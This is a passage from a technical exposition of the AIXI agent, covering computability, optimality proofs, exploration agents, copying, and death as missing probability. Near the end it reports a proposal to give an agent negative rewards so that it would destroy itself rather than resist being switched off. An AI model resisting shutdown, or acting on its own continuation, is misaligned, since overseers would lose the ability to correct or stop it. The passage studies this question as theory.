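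This environment would be computable, so it would have a positive prior weight, say 2^(−200). AIXI would match its own program at every step and receive only zeros. It would learn to predict those zeros, so its expected value would approach 0 and eventually fall below 2^(−200). (Values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1.) But the environment is deterministic and consistent with every observation so far, so its posterior weight is still at least 2^(−200), and a policy that deviates now is worth at least that much. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

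Some incomputable functions can still be approximated. A function is limit-computable if a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit-computable to be of any use as a guide to practical research. Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012, but he and Leike show that AIXI as he originally defined it, with an infinite horizon, is not limit-computable on at least some reference machines.

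They trace the failure to two causes. The first is ties between actions. If two actions are exactly equal in value, their estimated order may keep changing forever as the estimates improve, and no finite computation can confirm that the values are equal. The second is the rule that counts only futures that continue, because applying it would require a program to determine which environments never stop.

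The agent can avoid both problems by settling for an action whose value is within some small ε of the best and by counting rewards as they arrive. Leike and Hutter prove that after these changes, AIXI with an infinite horizon is limit-computable on every universal machine. The tolerance ε can shrink towards 0 over time, so the agent gives up little value.

A program can compute near-optimal actions for AIMU if the environment is computable and never stops. It only has to search far enough ahead that all later rewards together count for less than ε/2. This search may take an astronomical amount of time, but it always finishes. The extra difficulty for AIXI therefore comes from the universal mixture.

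### Bounded and approximate versions

Hutter also described a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, designed to do as well as any program of at most l bits that takes at most t units of time per step. Each such program outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward. AIXItl keeps only the programs for which it can find a proof, up to a set length, that they never overestimate this reward. At each step it runs all the programs it kept and takes the action with the highest estimate.

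AIXItl searches for proofs once, before the first step, and this takes time exponential in the permitted length of a proof. Each step then takes time of the order of t × 2^l, or about 10^27 seconds if programs can be up to 100 bits long and each gets a millisecond. AIXItl also has no advantage over a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions with a proof. Hutter claims, roughly, that if an AI problem has a computable solution at all, AIXItl is one.

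Practical versions replace both halves of the formula with methods that take less computation. The best known is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and others published in 2011. It replaces the sum over all programs with a technique from data compression, and it samples possible futures instead of searching them all. According to Hutter, the same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. These results show that the design can work in small domains, but not that it scales.

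Kim and Lee propose an agent called AIQI that predicts its own future reward for each available action instead of modeling the environment. It makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of possible predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but at random moments it takes an arbitrary action to keep exploring. Kim and Lee have also run experiments with a computable approximation.

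Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms built to approximate AIXI are still impractical in 2026, and that the theory has not been the main influence on modern AI. They see a possible link to large language models, because training a very large model to predict varied data can be viewed as a limited approximation of universal prediction, to which a developer could add explicit planning. They leave open how closely today's AI agents match the planning half of the formula.

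### What the formula refers to

AIXI's only information about its own situation is the history, a single sequence a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2 and so on. The formula has no term for the computer that runs the agent, its location, or how many computers are running the same agent. A program q in the sum may simulate a world that contains two identical robots, but it must still print one sequence of observations, so it needs a rule for which robot's camera supplies each observation. Two computers that ran the formula on the same history, with the same tie-breaking rule, would output the same action, and neither calculation would include a term for the other computer's rewards.

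## What has been proved about AIXI's optimality

Researchers have called AIXI optimal in at least five senses. By definition, AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior. Optimality in the other senses needs proof, and some of those senses either hold for every policy or fail in the class of all computable environments.

Below, V(π,ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν from the first step, multiplied by 1 − γ so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. A policy's shortfall in an environment is the best possible value there minus the policy's value.

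### The highest average score

A policy's value in the mixture, V(π,ξ), is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI maximises this average by definition, but the guarantee covers only the average, so another policy can do better in the true environment. In the earlier example, AIXI took action 1 with one step left. If the less likely program was the true one, AIXI received 0, while an agent that always takes action 0 would have received 0.4.

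Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed this average as a measure of intelligence. They had reviewed tests for people and animals, and they rejected the IQ scale because it only ranks a person within a population. Machines may differ from one another by orders of magnitude and keep improving, so Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale. From animal testing they took the use of rewards, since a tester cannot explain the task to every kind of machine. They concede that such a score mixes skill at a task with skill at finding out what the task is. The measure is

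Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V(π,ν)

Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure is the same sum as V(π,ξ), so AIXI has the highest possible score. (The 2007 version covers a slightly smaller class of environments and has no explicit discount.) They derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents that already put AIXI first, so its top score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent. The case for the measure has to rest on how well it matches what people mean by "intelligence".

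Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. A version of AIXI that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score.

Computable policies can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. For example, with γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry just over 99 per cent of the total weight, so a program that looks up AIXI's actions for those steps in a stored table and then acts arbitrarily scores within 0.01 of AIXI. A program with the right table exists, although no general procedure could fill in the table.

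### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that a policy with the highest value in a mixture is Pareto optimal, with no conditions on the class. Every environment has a positive weight in the mixture, so a policy that did better than AIXI in some environment and no worse in the rest would have a higher weighted average. This is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average.

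Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including a policy that always takes action 0. Suppose a rival did at least as well as the always-0 policy in every environment and better in some. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can reach. Some computable environment reproduces the observations in that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is 0, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

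Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments" because each one protects a particular policy. A buddy environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so the same problem arises in much smaller classes of environments. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

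### Self-optimisation

Hutter's 2002 paper also contains a stronger result for some classes of environments. A policy is self-optimising in a class if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the Bayesian agent that plans with a mixture of the environments in that class.

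The proof compares shortfalls. Let w(ν) be the prior weight of environment ν, and let D(π,ν) be the shortfall of policy π in ν, here measured in average reward per step. Let B be the Bayesian agent and π the policy that does well everywhere. Then

w(μ) D(B,μ) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) D(B,ν) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) D(π,ν)

The left inequality holds because shortfalls are never negative, so one term of the sum cannot exceed the whole sum. The right inequality holds because B has the highest weighted average value, and therefore the lowest weighted average shortfall. As the number of steps grows, π's shortfall goes to 0 in every environment, so the sum on the right goes to 0, and therefore B's shortfall in μ does too. If μ has a weight of 1/1,024 and the sum on the right is 0.00001, B's shortfall in μ is at most about 0.01.

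Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to any state it has left. Early mistakes therefore have no lasting effect on average reward, so one policy can explore thoroughly and still do well in every such environment.

The class of all computable environments does not meet the theorem's condition. In one environment, taking action 0 at the first step brings a reward of 1 at every step forever, and any other first action brings 0 forever. Another environment reverses the two outcomes. Every policy must choose its first action before it has any information, so none can do well in both. No policy is therefore self-optimising in the full class, so the theorem implies nothing about AIXI there.

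### Asymptotic optimality and the end of exploration

A fairer standard for environments with traps compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its shortfall from the best policy, measured from the current history onward, tends to 0 as the history grows. An agent that has fallen into a trap can satisfy this condition because, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out, its future rewards may be bad, but the best policy would do just as badly from there.

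The strong version requires the shortfall itself to go to 0 with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over all steps so far. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, while a weakly optimal one can keep exploring forever at a decreasing rate.

In 2010, Orseau showed that AIXI can stop exploring too soon, which refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. A small family of environments illustrates how this happens. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 before some step T and 1 from then on. The agent's prior gives positive weight to every possible T and to the environment in which action 1 always gives 0.

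With γ = 0.9, a failed test of action 1 loses half a reward for one step, or 0.05 on the scale used here. If the agent discovers that action 1 is rewarded, it gains at most 0.5. Let q be the total probability of the switching times that the agent has not yet ruled out. Testing can be worthwhile only if 0.5q > 0.05(1 − q), which means q > 1/11.

Each failed test rules out every T up to that step. The prior weights have a finite sum, so the total weight of the remaining switching times shrinks towards zero, and after enough failed tests q falls below 1/11. The agent then takes action 0, which gives the same reward whatever T is, so q stays the same and the agent never tests action 1 again. If T comes after the last test, the agent receives 0.5 at every step while a reward of 1 is available. This shortfall of 0.5 never shrinks, so the agent is not even weakly optimal.

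The same environments show that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal. If action 1 is never worth taking, a policy that tests it infinitely often has a shortfall of at least 0.05 at every test, so the shortfall does not go to 0. A policy that stops testing it misses any later switch. Kim and Lee cite a stronger theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee that its shortfall eventually stays below any fixed level under 1/4.

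Weak optimality is easier to achieve, because a policy can test action 1 at ever longer intervals, so that the average loss per step goes to 0. Lattimore and Hutter proved that weakly optimal agents exist for deterministic computable environments if the discount factor is constant, but not for some other discount functions. They also proved that no asymptotically optimal agent can be computable.

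### A universal prior that punishes deviation

Orseau's result leaves open whether AIXI succeeds at simpler tasks, such as predicting a sequence or choosing among a few slot machines. Leike and Hutter showed that nobody can guarantee this without further assumptions about the reference machine. For any computable policy π, they built a universal prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as π's expected value stays above a chosen threshold ε.

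The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds one environment, ν. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces observations with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first action that differs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 at every step for ever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

This is still a universal mixture, because it gives every environment in ξ a positive weight. But it is heavily biased toward ν, since ν and ξ are weighted 1 to ε.

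While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. Their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

If AIXI takes an action that differs from the one π prescribes, everything after it is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. The action's total value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, so if this value is above ε, AIXI's only optimal action is the one that π prescribes.

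Let ε be 0.01, and let π be the policy that always takes action 0. Suppose that in the true environment action 0 always gives a reward of 0.4 and action 1 always gives 1. Under ξ′, AIXI calculates that action 1 is worth at most about 0.0099, and that following π is worth about 0.4 once it has learned what action 0 gives. It then takes action 0 for ever and never receives the reward of 1. More experience doesn't help, because only observations made after deviating from π could count against ν.

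Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, they let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then also averages 1/3, which is worse than random guessing. An agent with a one-step horizon avoids the problem because it ignores later punishments.

Leike and Hutter's second construction applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps and, say, two actions, 0 and 1. The rigged machine treats the first m bits of each program as switches, one per step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program. So for every program in which action 0 has some effect at a given step, another program of the same length gives action 1 that effect. Averaged over all programs, the observations do not depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal. Leike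 and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and a longer lifetime would undo the effect.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI score close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure Υ, even though AIXI is exactly optimal under its own prior. This happens when the prior is dogmatic about a computable policy that itself scores close to the minimum.

An ordinary AIXI can also score badly on Υ. Leike and Hutter add an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. If the prior in Υ gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. With another choice of prior, a policy that does nothing comes close to the top score. A ranking by Υ is therefore meaningful only for a fixed reference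 machine.

### Why prediction recovers from a bad machine and action may not

By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, which affects a predictor's error only modestly. Leike and Hutter calculate that with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run any program for the original machine with about 7 extra bits. Those 7 bits raise Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error by about 2.4, no matter how many predictions are made.

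In the example with rewards of 0.4 and 1, the same 7 bits cause AIXI to receive 0.6 less reward than it could at every step, forever. Its predictions remain excellent because it is wrong only about action 1, which it never takes. Hutter's theorem that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value also holds under the dogmatic prior.

A passive predictor receives the next bit whatever its prior is, so the data eventually outweigh any fixed bias. But an agent's prior affects its actions, and its actions determine what it observes. A constant-factor difference in the prior's weights can change which action has the highest value, and the agent may then never make the observation that would correct the weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

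One proposal for excluding strange machines is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each simulate the other using a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. They also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to single out natural machines by the probability that one universal machine simulates another. His method required a stable distribution over machines, and none exists.

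The dogmatic prior construction proves only that bad machines exist, and nobody has shown that AIXI would behave this way on a machine that a programmer would actually choose. But the example with the unknown switching time works for any positive prior weights, so it doesn't require a special machine. Leike and Hutter trace both failures to discounting. Because early rewards count most, the agent has to start collecting them before it has explored enough, and it relies on its prior to decide what not to explore.

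### Agents that explore more

One remedy is to make the agent explore even when exploring does not maximise its expected reward. Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, normally acts as AIXI does. At intervals it calculates its expected information gain, which is how much it could expect to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in. If the gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon. The threshold falls towards 0 over time, so the agent keeps exploring as long as there is something to learn. It does not seek out random noise, because observing more noise of a known kind leaves the weights unchanged.

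BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal on every reference machine. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2017 survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes weak asymptotic optimality as the only non-trivial and non-subjective criterion then known for general environments.

Peter Sunehag and Hutter instead proposed an optimistic agent, which considers the environments that are still plausible given its data and acts as if it were in the one that offers the highest value. Either the agent receives the rewards it expected, or its observations count against that environment and it switches to another. In the example with rewards of 0.4 and 1, this agent would try action 1 early, because some plausible environment gives a high reward for it.

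*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, to the general framework. The agent draws one environment ρ at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights. It follows the best policy for ρ for one effective horizon, updates its weights on everything it has observed, and draws again. The fraction of future reward that falls beyond the horizon shrinks towards 0 over time.

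In an earlier example, an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 had 20 per cent of the weight, and AIXI with γ = 0.5 never tried action 1. A Thompson sampler draws that environment with probability 0.2 each time. The chance that it has not tried action 1 after 20 draws is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent.

Leike and colleagues prove the following for every true environment μ in a countable class whose members all have positive prior weight:

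E[ V*(h) − V(h) ] → 0 as the history h grows

Here V*(h) is the best possible value in μ after history h, V(h) is the value of the Thompson-sampling policy, and the expectation is over the histories that this policy produces in μ. The probability of a shortfall above any fixed size therefore also goes to 0. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also does not guarantee that the shortfall goes to 0 on each individual history, so large shortfalls may recur.

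The proof shows that the sampled environment ρ eventually agrees with μ on everything that matters for the choice of policy. As the history grows, the posterior weights settle down, and the environments that keep a substantial weight come to agree about the results of what the agent does. The agent keeps following the best policy for each of these environments with a probability that does not vanish. They must therefore also agree about the results of each of those policies. Let π_μ and π_ρ be the best policies for μ and ρ, and let δ be the small remaining disagreement about values. Then

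V(π_μ,μ) ≤ V(π_μ,ρ) + δ ≤ V(π_ρ,ρ) + δ ≤ V(π_ρ,μ) + 2δ

with all values taken after the current history. The middle step holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. The chain implies that in the true environment, the policy the agent is following is within 2δ of the best one. This argument fails for AIXI, because AIXI may never follow the best policy for an environment that it considers possible but unlikely.

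Thompson sampling meets a stricter standard when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Regret is the total reward an agent has lost since the start compared with the best policy for μ. Leike and colleagues show that, given recoverability and some conditions on the discount, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the loss per step goes to 0. Leike notes that no agent can guarantee this in all computable environments. In the environments where the first action decides everything, an agent that chooses wrongly loses a full reward at every later step.

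*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented Inq, the first agent shown to be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about its environment by doing so. Its value approaches the best possible value with probability 1 if its horizon is bounded. The impossibility proof for deterministic policies does not apply, because Inq explores at random. A small probability of running a test that loses reward reduces the policy's expected value only slightly at any one step, and that probability can shrink without the tests ever ending.

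Exploration can lead all these agents into disaster. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can become asymptotically optimal by walking into a trap, because every policy is equally bad there, and that BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it calculates to be very harmful or dangerous. AIXI would avoid such an action if its prior gave enough weight to the danger. A dogmatic prior makes harmless actions look fatal, but the same caution would save the agent in an environment where some actions really are fatal. No theorem can establish in advance whether the caution is warranted, and Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

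### How recent papers state the result

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly return to the claim that holds by definition. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, and call this "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". They state that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. They still use the Legg–Hutter score, with AIXI as its upper bound.

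They also report the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to work in ours. Restricting the class of environments would require strong extra assumptions, so they suggest that changing the reference machine could be a milder correction. They accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and propose training an approximate predictor on as much data as possible from the environments of interest. This would in effect replace an arbitrary prior with a learned one.

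Meulemans and colleagues describe AIXI as optimal with respect to its mixture and emphasise that the convergence of its predictions depends on the grain-of-truth condition. An environment that contains another AIXI agent can fail this condition because AIXI is not computable, so the environment may not be in the mixture's class.

Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts its own future reward instead of modelling the environment. For any ε above 0, suitable parameters ensure with probability 1 that its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε. AIQI can do this, and AIXI cannot, because AIQI takes a random action at a small, constant rate. The guarantee requires AIQI's class of predictors to include the true probabilities of its future rewards, which depend on its own behaviour. Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not necessarily self-optimising.

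Every result below that involves a true environment μ assumes that μ returns one observation to one agent at each step. This assumption fails when an environment can copy the agent.

| Result | What it says | The true environment μ it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward, and highest Υ | No policy has a higher average value under AIXI's own prior | None; the result concerns an average over all environments in the class |
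| Pareto optimality | No policy does at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere; the same is true of every policy | None; the result compares values across the whole class |
| Convergence of AIXI's value estimates | AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value | One μ with positive prior weight |
| Self-optimisation | The Bayesian agent's average reward approaches the best possible | One μ from a class in which some single policy does well everywhere, such as ergodic Markov decision processes |
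| Failure of asymptotic optimality | AIXI can stop exploring and keep a permanent shortfall | At least one computable μ in which this happens |
| Dogmatic prior | AIXI follows a given computable policy while that policy's expected value stays above ε | Any μ |
| BayesExp | The average shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1 | Any one μ in the class |
| Thompson sampling | The expected shortfall goes to 0 | Any one μ in a countable class, with positive prior weight |
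| Inq | The shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1, given a bounded horizon | Any one computable μ |
| AIQI | The shortfall eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1 | One μ in which AIQI's class of predictors includes the true probabilities of its own future rewards |

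## Why the proofs do not cover an agent that can be copied

The theorems that compare AIXI with the best possible agent, or its predictions with the correct ones, assume a true environment μ that assigns probabilities to the possible next observations, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. When an environment copies the agent, several next observations occur at once, so the environment alone does not supply such probabilities.

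### Several next observations

Suppose an operator offers to copy an agent to a second computer. If the agent refuses, it receives a reward of 0.6. If it accepts, the new copy on the second computer receives 1 and the one on the first computer receives 0. Nothing about the offer is random, and the agent knows all the terms. For simplicity, only the next reward counts.

Copying resembles a coin flip that gives a reward of 1 or 0, but only one of the two possible continuations of the history occurs after a flip, and μ gives each a probability of one half. After the copying, one computer holds a history that ends in a reward of 1, and the other holds a history that ends in a reward of 0. For each of these histories, the probability that some computer holds it is 1. The two probabilities add up to 2, so they cannot serve as μ(o | h,a).

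AIMU's recursion multiplies each reward by the probability of the observation that contains it. Even if the operator gave AIMU a complete description of both computers, the recursion would still lack these probabilities.

### What a complete description leaves out

Someone who wakes up without an alarm may not know what time it is. The possible times belong to different ways the world could be, so learning more about the world removes the doubt. *Against Self-Location* (2024) contrasts this with a man who does not know whether he is Dr Evil or a duplicate of Dr Evil. Both men exist in the same world, so even a full description of that world would not settle which one he is. The paper calls this second kind of doubt pure self-locating uncertainty.

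In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his body, which will destroy it, and later run a simulation of him. The patient asks whether he will wake up in the simulation. His doctor replies that there is a human being now and a computer running a simulation later, and that there is no further fact. Müller points out that no outside test could settle the question, because the simulated person would report having woken up either way. He objects that calling the question meaningless leaves the patient without guidance. AIMU would have the same difficulty with the operator's offer, since it has to output an action.

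Jones and Müller argue in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) that a physical theory cannot always give a probabilistic description of what every agent observes, a limitation they call Restriction A. Their most dramatic case comes from quantum mechanics, but *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) notes that they also construct cases of duplication in classical physics. It adds that the restriction concerns unusual situations, and that physics gives well-tested probabilities in ordinary laboratory work.

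One proposal is to treat all copies alike. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) describes two copies of an observer, Alice, who have not yet read a measurement result. Even if Alice knows the exact physical state of the universe, each copy can wonder which one she is. Under the principle of indifference, each copy should divide her confidence equally among all copies in the same internal state. Many theories of self-location accept this principle, but Jones and Müller challenge it.

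The principle also applies too late for AIMU. It covers copies that already exist and have not yet seen anything that distinguishes them, but AIMU has to answer the operator before the copying, when there is only one agent and it has no doubt about which one it is. To use the copies' later probabilities in its decision, AIMU needs a further assumption about how their rewards count for it now.

### How the counting rule changes the decision

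Someone therefore has to add a rule for counting copies, and the rule determines whether the agent should accept.

| Rule | Value of accepting | Choice when refusing pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the copies' rewards | 0.5 | Refuse |
| Add the copies' rewards | 1 | Accept |
| Follow the original body | 0 | Refuse |
| Follow the new copy | 1 | Accept |

More generally, suppose the new copy has weight w and the one that stays has weight 1 − w. Accepting is then worth w, so the agent should accept if w is above 0.6. Averaging and following the original body both lead the agent to refuse here only because refusing pays 0.6. If refusing paid 0.4, an agent that averages would accept, while one that follows the original body would still refuse.

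Agents that use these different rules can agree about all the rewards each computer will receive. Orseau interprets equal weights in two ways. The agent may care equally about all its direct copies, or it may predict that it will become one of them without knowing which. Both lead to 0.5. Adding the rewards makes sense only as caring about the copies, because weights that total 2 cannot be the probabilities of becoming one copy or the other.

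Experience cannot establish the right rule either. Suppose the operator makes ten rounds of copies on the same terms, whether or not the agents agree. This produces 1,024 agents, one for each possible sequence of ten rewards. One has received ten 1s, as someone who follows the new copy would predict, and another has received ten 0s, as someone who follows the original body would predict. The fact that 672 of the agents have received between four and six 1s supports equal weights only if we treat the majority as typical, which already gives every agent the same weight.

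### What loses its reference point

Without μ, AIMU is undefined, and there is no best possible value to compare another agent's value with. The convergence theorems also depend on μ, because they take expectations over the histories it produces. The claim that an agent's shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1 therefore has no definite meaning in a world that keeps copying the agent, unless someone supplies a counting rule.

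Copying causes a more basic failure than the lack of a grain of truth, which Meulemans and colleagues emphasise, because it leaves nothing definite to compare AIXI with. When the mixture lacks a grain of truth, it leaves out the true environment μ, but AIMU is still defined for that μ, and a theorist can ask how far AIXI falls short of AIMU.

Each copy of AIXI can still choose actions, because AIXI's formula needs only a history and every copy has one. Orseau notes in his 2014 conference slides that AIXI, unlike AIMU, can be carried over directly to a world with copying because its definition does not depend on a particular environment. Copies that receive different rewards have different histories, so they give different weights to the environments in the mixture. Each continues to choose the action with the highest expected reward.

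By definition, AIXI also still has the highest expected reward averaged over the environments in its mixture. But each of those environments sends a single stream of observations to a single agent, so the average does not specify how much the other copies' rewards should count.

### Replacing the copies with a lottery

Choosing a rule and continuing as before works for many rules. A short derivation from the definitions shows this for the case where each copy's observations depend only on its own history, action and location, so that the copies do not affect one another.

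Give the first agent a weight of 1. Whenever the environment copies an agent, divide that agent's weight among its copies according to the rule. Then define

μ_w(o | h,a) = (weight of the copies with history h that observe o after action a) / (weight of all copies with history h)

If the environment is itself random, the weights in μ_w are expected weights. Since μ_w(o | h,a) sums to 1 over all observations o, μ_w is an ordinary single-slot environment, meaning one with a single agent that is never copied. With equal weights, the operator's offer becomes a lottery that yields 1 or 0 with probability one half each. If a program can compute the copying, the observations and the weights, μ_w is computable and has positive weight in AIXI's mixture. AIMU then exists for μ_w, and the usual theorems apply to it.

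"Equal weights" is also ambiguous, because the weight can be divided equally at each copying or equally among the final copies. Suppose the first copying produces agents A and B, whose next observations differ, and B then accepts a second offer, which turns it into B1 and B2. At the final step, A receives a reward of 0, while B1 and B2 receive 1 each. Dividing the weight at each copying gives A one half and B1 and B2 a quarter each, for a value of 0.5. Weighting the three final copies equally gives 2/3. If refusing the first offer gives a reward of 0.6 at the final step, the agent should refuse under the first method and accept under the second.

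Counting the final copies equally does not produce an environment in the usual sense, because the probability of an observation would depend on a later action, which the framework forbids. The observation that identifies B would have probability 2/3 if B later accepts the second offer and 1/2 if it does not. Adding the copies' rewards fails because the total weight exceeds 1 and can grow without limit. Dividing the weight at each copying avoids both problems.

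The reduction recovers statements about the copies as weighted by the rule. For example, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared prediction error holds for μ_w, but it now limits a weighted average over copies rather than an average over histories that might have occurred.

The bound holds for every computable rule of this kind, including rules that contradict one another. Suppose the operator goes on copying AIXI agents for a long time without asking them, and the new copy receives a reward of 1 each time. Equal weights imply a probability of 0.5 for that reward, while a rule that always gives the new copy nine tenths of the weight implies 0.9. Under each rule, most of the weight belongs to copies that have received a 1 about as often as the rule implies, and their predictions approach that probability. The same agents satisfy both bounds, so the convergence theorem gives no reason to prefer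 either rule.

The reduction does not give a guarantee to each copy. In a real lottery, the chance of twenty 1s in a row is about one in a million, but after twenty rounds of copying, one of the 1,048,576 agents is certain to have that record. That agent will probably assign a high probability to another 1, because a very short program that prints only 1s fits everything it has observed. Under equal weights, μ_w gives another 1 a probability of one half. This large error is consistent with the theorem because the agent has less than a millionth of the total weight.

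The phrase "with probability 1" changes meaning in the same way. In a lottery, it means that the exceptions have no chance of occurring, but with endless copying, the exceptional copies may exist and only their total weight is 0.

### What holds for a single lineage

Some guarantees need no weights at all. A lineage is one path through successive copies, from the first agent to one later copy or onward without end. Its actions and observations form a single sequence. Suppose a deterministic environment with a K-bit program would have returned exactly these observations to these actions. By dominance, the product of the probabilities that ξ gave to the observations never falls below 2^(−K). It follows that

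Σ_t (1 − p_t) ≤ K ln 2

where p_t is the probability that ξ gave to the observation that arrived at step t. With a 100-bit program, the sum is at most about 69, however often the environment copies the agent. The lineage that receives a 1 every time has a much shorter program than that, so its predictions soon become excellent.

Most lineages have no such program. If every agent is copied into two at every step forever, there is a lineage for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. These sequences are uncountably many and programs only countably many, so the programs cover only a negligible share of the lineages. A similar limit applies after finitely many rounds. After n rounds there are 2^n records of n bits each, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter than a record. Programs that short can therefore reproduce the records of fewer than one copy in 1,024.

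The remaining lineages still have a weaker guarantee. On every sequence, including the one the unluckiest copy sees, the total logarithmic loss of ξ exceeds that of a predictor that gives every bit probability one half by at most a fixed number of bits. This bound limits errors in predicting what the lineage observed, but it does not cover the results of actions the lineage never took, so it does not imply that the agent acted well.

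The agent also cannot use these bounds to answer the operator. All later lineages share the same history before the copying, and nothing in that history distinguishes them. Choosing a lineage in advance gives one copy all the weight, which is again a counting rule.

### Deletion as missing probability

An environment that can copy agents may also delete them, and here the existing mathematics does better. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the probability of death at a step as the probability missing from the semimeasure:

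L(h,a) = 1 − Σ_o μ(o | h,a)

The agent dies if the environment returns no observation. Its policy needs a history that ends in an observation to choose the next action, so the interaction cannot continue. AIXI estimates its risk of death with the same expression, using ξ in place of μ.

Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state whose reward is always 0. They add one observation to the environment, assign it the missing probability, and make it repeat forever once it occurs. Every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the old one. An agent can therefore plan around its death without explicitly representing it, and it behaves as if death had a reward of 0, though no designer chose that number.

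This hidden zero makes behaviour depend on whether rewards are positive or negative. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, AIMU avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, AIMU takes one. With γ = 0.9, for example, a life with a reward of 0.5 at every step is worth 5, and death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes that life worth −5 but leaves death at 0. In environments that never stop, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best.

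Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this effect as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of resisting attempts to switch it off. They concede that such an agent would pose its own dangers, and that it would be hard to give it a fairly safe way to destroy itself.

Their other theorems concern what AIXI learns about its risk of death. In a computable environment where death is impossible, its estimate of the risk tends to 0. In a risky environment, the estimate also tends to 0 if the agent keeps surviving, whatever the true risk is. To prove this, Martin and colleagues compare the true environment with a safe version, which rescales the probabilities of the observations so that they add up to 1. Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe version gains weight relative to the true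 one. If the risk is 10 per cent per step, surviving 50 steps multiplies the odds of the true environment against the safe one by 0.9^50, or about 1/194. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the true environment over the safe one, and a dead agent cannot update its weights.

AIXI grows more confident only about the results of actions it takes. In one example, one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it receives no evidence about the cliff and can keep assigning a high probability to dying if it jumped.

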